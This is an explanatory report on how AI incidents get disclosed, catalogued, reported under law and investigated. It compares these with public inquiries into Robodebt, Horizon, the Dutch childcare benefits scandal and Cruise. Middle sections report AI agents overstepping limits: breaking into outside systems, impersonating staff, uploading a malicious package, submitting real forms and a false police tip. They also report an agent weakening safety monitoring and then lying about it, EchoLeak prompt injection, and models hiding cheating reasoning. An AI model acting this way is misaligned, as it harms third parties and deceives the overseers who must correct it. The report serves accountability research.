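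For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed corporate security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, insurance brokers and others (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*). Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators to leave out recommendations, or to present their findings aloud and write no report. Lawyers also restricted who inside the company could see the results, so the engineers who had to repair the network might never read how the hacker got in. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers influence risk assessments in the same way before any breach, so that plaintiffs will find no paper trail.

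Interviews show that fear of a lawsuit can keep a company from creating a record at all. This is worse for an investigator than a secret report, which a judge can order the company to hand over. The interviews can't show how often companies avoid creating records or how many later breaches this causes.

A case against Capital One shows how a court victory for plaintiffs can add to the problem. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 106 million people from the bank. Its law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a forensic company that already had a contract with the bank for the same kind of work. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The magistrate found that the bank would have wanted much the same report even if nobody had sued. The bank had first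 paid Mandiant out of a business budget and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

The customers' lawyers got a detailed account of the breach, but other companies' lawyers could see that a report is harder to keep from a plaintiff if it is shared with the people who need it. In January 2021 a court in Washington reached a similar decision against Clark Hill, a law firm whose client had sued it over a hack. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* argues that Congress should instead create a new kind of privilege to encourage thorough investigations after a breach.

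### Facts that only a lawsuit uncovered

Supporters of liability can point to the tobacco papers and the data from George McGee's Tesla, which might have stayed hidden without lawsuits. Hospitals have also learned from lawsuits. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz surveyed and interviewed hospital staff responsible for risk and safety for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). She found that many hospitals had become more open with patients despite the threat of lawsuits, and that claims sometimes alerted them to errors their own reporting systems had missed.

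This evidence is compatible with the findings about privilege. Tobacco executives wrote down a great deal during decades when smokers kept losing in court, while a modern company's lawyers may intervene before anyone starts writing. The Tesla data was different because the car recorded it automatically. Fear of liability probably affects explanations, which people have to write, more than automatic logs, though a company can still delete logs or decide not to keep them.

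### A simple model

Some invented numbers can help to compare the remedies. Suppose a company knows of a failure that nobody outside has noticed, and cares only about money. It discloses the failure if

*C* < *p* × (*L* + *K*)

where *C* is the cost of disclosing, *p* is the chance that someone finds out anyway, *L* is the liability the company then faces, and *K* is an extra penalty for having concealed the failure. The penalty therefore has to exceed *C* / *p* − *L*.

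Suppose the liability is $100 million. If the company has no protection, disclosure makes that liability certain, so *C* is also $100 million. With a 30 percent chance of discovery and no penalty, silence costs only $30 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded 100 / 0.3 − 100, or about $233 million. The table shows how a use limit and better logs change that figure.

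| Remedy | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $100 million | 30% | More than $233 million |
| A use limit | $40 million | 30% | More than $33 million |
| Better logs that outsiders can inspect | $100 million | 60% | More than $67 million |
| Both | $40 million | 60% | None |

The use limit appears to work best, but this assumes that it cuts the cost of disclosing to $40 million. Judging by the apology laws, it might not, because a victim who learns of a failure can look for other evidence. If the cost fell only to $90 million, the penalty would still have to exceed $200 million. A use limit may also save the company money by taking compensation away from victims, which better logs would not do.

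If a failure has only a 5 percent chance of being discovered and the company has no protection, the penalty for withholding facts would have to exceed $1.9 billion, or 19 times the liability. Regulators have penalized companies such as the robotaxi operator Cruise for withholding facts, but they would struggle to justify a penalty that large. For such failures, improving the chance of discovery makes more sense.

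The model leaves out reputation, which can discourage or encourage disclosure. A company may stay quiet to avoid bad publicity, but if others catch it hiding something, it may lose more trust than if it had confessed. In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, tried to break into its database, and impersonated its staff. Both organizations published accounts on the same day in November, though no regulator had required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. In the model, that puts *p* close to 1.

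Employees may also leak, which raises the chance of discovery, and a company can't be sure how many would. A developer that will need a regulator's trust for its next model also has a reason to be honest about a failure in its current one, even if that failure would otherwise never have come out.

The model's most serious omission is that it assumes the company already knows what happened. The research on privilege suggests that a company facing a large penalty for concealment might choose not to investigate, so that it has nothing to conceal. The company can also reduce the chance of discovery by keeping fewer logs, though prosecutors may soon make keeping fewer logs riskier. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that on 3 December 2026, U.S. Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memo to consider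 whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its staff and its AI did. The memo mentions arrangements under which an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs. It does not require anyone to keep particular records, but a company that keeps none may have to explain why.

### The most useful report is also the most dangerous

A candid report on an AI incident may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (November 2026), Joseph Hoefer points out that these details are extremely valuable for preventing the next incident, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor who wants to prove what the company knew.

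He gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, who criticized the delay. A safety engineer would want to know why the company took two months to notice. If the police had arrested somebody because of the tip, that person's lawyer would have asked the same question.

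The overlap Hoefer describes is real but partial. Another developer needs to know what in its training or instructions led the model to contact the police, and has little use for the name of the employee who overlooked an alert. A lawyer trying to prove negligence might want that name more than anything else in the report. An investigator could leave out names without making the report much less useful for prevention. The hardest facts to separate are warnings that managers received and ignored, such as the escapes OpenAI saw in May, because they both explain the failure and suggest fault.

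Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarizes a playbook for AI companies by Michael Celone of MIT and five co-authors, who argue that the risk of lawsuits makes companies produce too little formal knowledge about their own failures. Their plan keeps automatic factual records separate from investigations that lawyers direct, and adds a process for turning warning signs into engineering requirements. The lawyers' privileged investigation begins when the system's own data crosses a threshold set in advance, which should stop a company from calling everything privileged after the fact. But the threshold would presumably catch the worst failures, so the public might get the logs of those failures without the explanation.

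The playbook also notes that European law gives companies a reason not to withhold evidence. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court may presume that a product was defective if the company disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. This works like the model's concealment penalty, but it applies only after somebody has sued. Celone and his co-authors also propose legislation to protect companies from liability connected with reporting safety incidents.

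Nobody has yet shown that such protection would make AI companies more open. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report on harm from AI agents, says only that immunity encourages openness "in principle". Companies' behavior so far has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic had no immunity when it reported to the government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. By contrast, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two incidents from May and June 2026 that emerged only later. Such a delay could result from fear of liability or from a company not noticing what its agents had done.

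The best evidence for protection comes from Danish and Dutch air traffic controllers, who were worried about their own careers and possible prosecution. This evidence supports protecting individual engineers. It is much weaker support for protecting their company from claims, especially since Michigan's hospitals became more open while still compensating the patients they had harmed.

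## Can incident databases and reporting duties build an authoritative record?

Even if an AI company does not become more open, outsiders can collect what is already public about its failures, and legislators can order it to report the rest. Volunteers began cataloguing AI failures in 2018, and a few legislatures have since passed laws requiring companies to report the most serious ones.

### How an event becomes an entry

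In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept making the same mistakes and nobody was keeping a shared record of them. He took the idea from aviation. Anyone can submit a news story through the database's website if there is a plausible argument that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Editors review the submission and group it with other stories about the same event.

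By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, and it has grown since. They range from a patrol robot that drove homeless people away to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 4,743 reports attached to these incidents, with as many as 58 for one incident. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a handful had submitted hundreds, and the busiest were current or former editors. The collection therefore partly reflects what a few people noticed.

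The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also relies on volunteers and public submissions. Its entries summarize each event, discuss its causes and consequences, and link to news coverage. It had 1,060 complete entries by December 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor's software crawls the web for news stories and classifies them, as Wei and Heim explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). It therefore depends less on people submitting stories, but just as much on what journalists cover.

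The three collections define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC include events that could have caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If OpenAI's agents had escaped in July without breaking into anything, and the press had reported it, the first two could have listed the escape as an incident.

Editors also sort entries into categories. Sidhu and colleagues describe several schemes that the AI Incident Database hosts, including one for the technical cause of a failure and one for the kind of harm. The technical scheme at least requires editors to mark each label as "known" or "potential". But nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a chart of incidents by cause covers only the labeled entries.

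### What press reports cannot settle

Journalists can usually find out that a car crashed or a chatbot gave bad advice, but they rarely see the company's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after its system misidentified a stop sign. A database editor with limited information might record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, although engineers would have to fix a different fault in each case.

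According to Richards and colleagues, most incidents in the database have no published findings from an official investigation. The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a rare exception. A researcher was able to draw 24 detailed sources of risk from the public reporting on it, but only because official investigators had already published what went wrong inside Uber.

The databases can't establish rates either. If entries about chatbots double in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or editors may have had more articles to read. It is also unclear what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one model that harms many people has caused one incident or many. A hiring model that wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants could be one entry, while two misidentified shoppers could be two entries.

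Reporting gaps are much better understood in aviation than in AI. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, and there is no comparable estimate for AI. At least ten other systems feed into the FAA's main one, and air traffic control employees often add details to a collision that somebody else has already reported.

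Disputed facts are even harder to handle. An editor could attach both OpenAI's account of what its agents were trying to get from Hugging Face and the different account by Wijk and colleagues, but couldn't test either. Keeping both accounts together is useful to a later investigator, but it doesn't give the company or its critics a reason to change their minds.

### What follows an incident

Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database has not become the engineering resource its founder wanted. They think it is more useful for studying how companies and governments react to failures, and they looked for incidents to which a developer or deployer had officially and publicly responded. They found 48 among the 962 incidents, or 5 percent. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, but even among incidents added since then, the figure was 5.8 percent.

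Knowing who was responsible for an incident did not seem to do much to bring about a response. Many incidents in which a big technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few formal responses or none. The strongest demands for legislation came after deepfakes whose makers nobody had identified. Harmed organizations also seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. This is tentative, with only 48 cases, but it fits the attention the break-in at Hugging Face received.

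In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries. They listed possible responses from a sample of 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for those responses in the summaries and linked articles for every incident. Someone acknowledged the harm in 54 percent of incidents, and someone attributed responsibility in 47 percent. Only 28 percent led to any reform and 15 percent to any remedy. Compensation appeared in 6 percent, and the company withdrew the product or feature in 4 percent.

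Xiao and colleagues also found that the responsible party had communicated about the incident in 51 percent of cases, roughly ten times the share Richards and colleagues found. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. A spokesperson's explanation to a reporter could count in the AIAAIC study, whereas Richards and colleagues required a report that an editor had tagged as an official response.

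The smallest figures are the least reliable. The language model classified 87 percent of the actions correctly in a sample that people checked, and a 13 percent error rate could easily distort a category that covers 4 percent of incidents. Compensation that a company paid in private wouldn't appear in the data. Still, it would take many such payments to overturn the finding that companies talk about failures far more often than they repair the harm.

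### What the law requires

A reporting law can uncover facts that no journalist has, because the company itself must write the report. The laws in the European Union, California and New York differ in what they cover and when they apply.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same definition as California |
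| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market-surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if the danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Near misses | No | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
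| Who may see the report | Authorities, under confidentiality rules | Officials; exempt from public-records requests, with anonymized annual summaries from 2027 | State officials, with an annual public report from the office |
| Whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower directive | Specific protection for staff who manage serious safety risks | No specific protection; the state's general labor law applies |
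| In force in December 2026 | Not yet in practice | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

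California's law is therefore the only one of the three that now has much practical effect, and it defines a catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and Hugging Face asked for a tenth of that sum. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. A biased hiring model would fall far short of the law's threshold.

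In both the EU and California, the reporting period also starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report on time months after the harm. Californians will get a yearly summary without company names, which may reveal a pattern but won't let a victim check what a company told the state.

Confidentiality can make people more candid, as with NASA's reports. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that few systems serve both learning and accountability. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers. California partly separates learning from accountability by sending reports to its emergency office while its attorney general enforces the law, but the emergency office can share the reports with other agencies.

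Under Article 73, a company must tell the authorities before it alters an AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. This rule would be valuable to any later investigator. Because developers update software constantly, it could matter more than the reporting deadline.

### The American key practices

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents, though a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would create a path toward federal reporting. In October 2026, the technical standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA, and CISA, which protects civilian networks, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision.

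The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. Nobody outside the company has to be harmed. The escapes that OpenAI saw in May would qualify, though they probably would not have met California's definition. A *control near miss* is an event that falls short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, an engineer might report a near miss after finding that a test environment meant to be sealed has an open internet connection, even if no agent has used it yet.

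A control incident is one in which the AI system causes the trouble, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data. The agencies exclude from this category cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. That distinction helps engineers, but a company may not know which kind of case it has until it investigates.

According to Hoefer's summary, the agencies want companies to preserve evidence after an incident, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the root causes and write an after-action report. Companies should also strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. The agencies also want them to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance includes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

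If companies followed all this, the resulting record would be far better than anything in the press databases. But they don't have to. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it put a senior defense official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The agencies have also left severity scoring for future work, so two companies could describe similar escapes quite differently.

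Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But these practices are voluntary, so victims can't enforce them, and the company decides what to tell the people it has harmed. A police department or a platform like Hugging Face can draw enough attention to get answers, but a person whose data an agent copied may never know to ask.

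### What companies have reported themselves

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that the agents at Hugging Face were its own, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts of its tests, and it urges other developers to do the same. The review covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is roughly one incident per 47,000 records, a rate that nobody could calculate from news stories. However, Anthropic decided what counted as an incident, and nobody can add its figure to another company's unless both use the same definition.

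Anthropic's explanation became more troubling over the following weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it wrote that its models had reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. In a further report on 9 September, it added that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In the most worrying case, a model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The two explanations are compatible, but someone who read only the first might have thought that fixing the test environment would be enough.

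In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a wider range of cases, including some on government websites. A model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form found the real one when the copy failed to load. It submitted one application in May and nineteen more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Spotting and investigating the first application might have prevented the other nineteen.

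The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented tasks on random web pages and carried them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. One could argue that this was not a control incident, since the company had instructed the model to make up tasks and perform them.

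An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip on 18 July, and the company warned them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of those days, according to dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Under a rule like California's, which allows 15 days from discovery, the remaining nine days would have counted as prompt.

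Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had worked, since a filter had marked the tip as spam, but pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. The public learned from the police when Anthropic had discovered the tip. An account that included only the company's side would have been accurate but would have left out something important.

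OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Some therefore took four or five months to become public. Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. On 20 October the company described two newer cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had better access to the evidence than anyone else, yet according to ABC News it said it had no satisfying explanation.

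Ranking companies by how many cases they publish would be a mistake because, as with Denmark's air traffic controllers, a higher number may reflect more openness or a better search. A developer with no published incidents may have unusually safe agents, or may never have reread its transcripts. Better automated monitoring would help but would not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

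### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of causes when an agent fails. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a vague task or a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an important fact. The term does not imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.

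Applied to the false tip, the gap in Anthropic's instructions is a contextual factor, and inventing a sighting is a cognitive error. Whether something in the model's training made such inventions likely is a question about system factors, and it is the hardest one for an outsider to answer. Each kind of record would help with part of the explanation:

| Record | What it contains | What it could reveal about the false tip |
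|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, pages the model read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | Whether the model's reasoning mentioned that the form was real |
| System documents and access | Exact version and settings, recent changes to training or software, a way to run the model | Whether the model does it again, and whether an earlier version did |
| Tool information | The browser or other tools, their permissions, errors and state at the time | Whether a setting could have blocked the submission |

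Ezell and colleagues suggest that the initial report should contain redacted logs, the exact system version, basic settings and a description of the tools. The developer should keep complete logs, training documents and a history of changes, and hand them over if an investigator asks. After a severe incident, it may also have to give investigators secure access to the model.

A public notice may explain little without these records. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public notices describe the attack. But they don't include the logs that would show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized it as suspicious and obeyed anyway, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix dealt with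 the cause.

Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning as evidence that may be unreliable, and check it against what the agent did. It is probably the most tempting evidence to rely on, because it can look like a confession. OpenAI's researchers, for example, have caught a model planning in writing to cheat on a test. But written reasoning does not always match whatever produced the model's answer, and researchers have found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it.

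All of this depends on how long the company keeps the records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The false tip came from an internal test, and Anthropic still had enough evidence to find it after 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and nobody had noticed anything wrong, a 30-day limit would have erased the company's copy six weeks before anyone looked for it. Longer storage would put more private conversations at risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or handle a user's money.

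## What have public and regulatory inquiries into automated systems established?

Investigators can use stored logs only if the company hands them over. Some public inquiries can compel evidence, and governments have held several into automated systems that harmed people. These inquiries are the closest thing so far to truth commissions for automated harm, because they looked for a pattern across thousands of victims. The analogy is loose, since most of the officials involved were trying to save money or protect an institution rather than terrorize people.

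The two best-known inquiries, into Robodebt in Australia and Horizon in Britain, concerned ordinary software that did not use machine learning. Finding out what had gone wrong still took many years, even though nobody had to interpret a model.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, and each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

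Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns nothing while claiming, so the $6,500 she receives is correct. But averaging spreads her $26,000 in wages over the whole year, as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and was entitled to a benefit of only $50 (500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100)). The department bills her for the other $450 a fortnight, a total of $5,850. To clear the false debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

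The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled a class action the following year. The settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, nearly all of it in refunds and canceled debts, with A$112 million in compensation.

The court case did not explain how an unlawful scheme had lasted more than four years. In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian inquiry, to find out who had designed the scheme and how they had handled warnings. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry, for which the government set aside about A$30 million. She reported in July 2023.

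The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could compel testimony and documents. Witnesses who were not already facing charges could not refuse to answer for fear of self-incrimination, but their answers could not be used against them in later court cases. The commission heard 115 witnesses and issued 180 notices to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents.

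In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, documents were more useful than many of the witnesses. The commission's report quotes emails and briefs at length because "direct evidence of what happened has been so lacking". The documents showed that government lawyers warned in late 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal ministers approved in 2015 omitted the warning. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked the firm to finalize it.

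Holmes's report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023), and she condemned "dishonesty and collusion" (InDaily, *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report*, 2023). She found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed his colleagues to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about the law.

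In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. She sent the relevant parts to the heads of several agencies, according to a summary by the Attorney-General's Department. Secrecy protects a future trial, as with the evidence that Chile's truth commission sealed, but victims could not tell whom Holmes had referred or check what the agencies did in response.

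The agencies moved slowly. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. It reversed that decision in 2025, after an inspector found that its head had not fully withdrawn from the matter despite a conflict of interest. According to AAP, it eventually found that Morrison was not corrupt and blamed federal departments for his failure to realize that their advice was misleading. Holmes had not accused him of corruption in her public findings, so the two conclusions are compatible, but that may not satisfy people who had waited years for somebody to answer for the scheme.

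Victims got more from the civil courts, where they used evidence from the royal commission to challenge the earlier settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original amount.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches as independent contractors, had to make up any shortfall between the cash they held and the amount Horizon recorded. Bugs in the system made money appear to be missing. If Horizon wrongly showed £20,000 in a till that held £15,000, the subpostmaster owed £5,000 and might be charged with theft.

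English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them.

Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in its Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls and had done so, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal costs.

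The inquiry that followed began in 2020 without the power to compel evidence. The government gave it that power in June 2021, after the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, had to establish what went wrong and who knew about it. Like the chair of any British public inquiry, he could not rule on liability.

Witnesses at Williams's inquiry could refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had helped convict subpostmasters, wanted an assurance that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him. Williams declined to ask the Attorney General for one. Jenkins still testified over four days in June 2024, after Williams had warned him of his right to silence. Australia's royal commission removed that right but limited how courts could use the answers. In Britain,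 witnesses kept the right, and prosecutors could use whatever they said. The Australian rule seems better for building a record, but it interferes more with a later trial.

Williams heard 298 witnesses, and the inquiry gathered more than two million pages at a cost of tens of millions of pounds. Although Williams had the power to demand documents, the Post Office disclosed some so late that he had to postpone hearings in 2023.

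Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves a detailed account of who was responsible to a later volume. He put compensation first because many claimants were old or ill and some had died waiting. He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organization kept insisting that its data was accurate.

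Parliament had already quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in May 2024, four months after a television drama made the scandal front-page news. Payments to victims passed £1 billion in 2025. The inquiry was still hearing evidence when the drama aired, so its findings can't explain the law's timing, though two years of public testimony had probably made the injustice harder to dispute.

Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, and had identified seven suspects by mid-2025. They planned to study Williams's final findings before sending files to prosecutors, and did not expect trials before 2027. Waiting may give prosecutors a stronger case, but the events they must prove go back more than two decades, and witnesses may remember less as time passes.

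### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a system closer to modern AI, a risk-scoring model trained on earlier childcare benefit applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International later found that officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had no particular error to look for and little basis for overruling the model.

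A high score led to a check, but a separate rule determined how much the family had to repay. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not document a small part of that payment, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 but could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. Other families lost benefits without the model's involvement, because investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped payments to the parents who used it. A better model would therefore have spared some families an unjustified check, but it would not have changed the harsh repayment rule.

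The Dutch parliament held two inquiries into the childcare benefits scandal. For the first, a committee set up in July 2020 questioned witnesses under oath for about two weeks that November and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December. The committee criticized the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts, which had upheld the repayment rule for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

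The committee's questioning drew attention to a 2017 memo in which Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned that the authority was treating parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

The second inquiry lasted two years and looked at decades of anti-fraud policy. Witnesses had to testify under oath, but courts could not use their answers as evidence against them. In February 2024 its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, concluded that all three branches of the state had failed and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. The first inquiry had greater political consequences because it was fast, but the second explained more.

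Findings against the institutions led to compensation and fines more often than to criminal punishment. Days after the 2020 report, ministers promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The authorities have since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, though families with larger losses have waited years for an individual assessment. The data-protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal fraud blacklist. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation.

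### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California regulators exposed the dragging, the most important fact in the case, within about three weeks.

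Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said the video they showed ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. The company later hired lawyers, who found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings with officials, and that employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it.

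On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it considered them unsafe and partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Three further penalties followed:

| Authority | Penalty | What it was for |
|---|---:|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| Federal road-safety regulator | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
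| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence the federal investigation |

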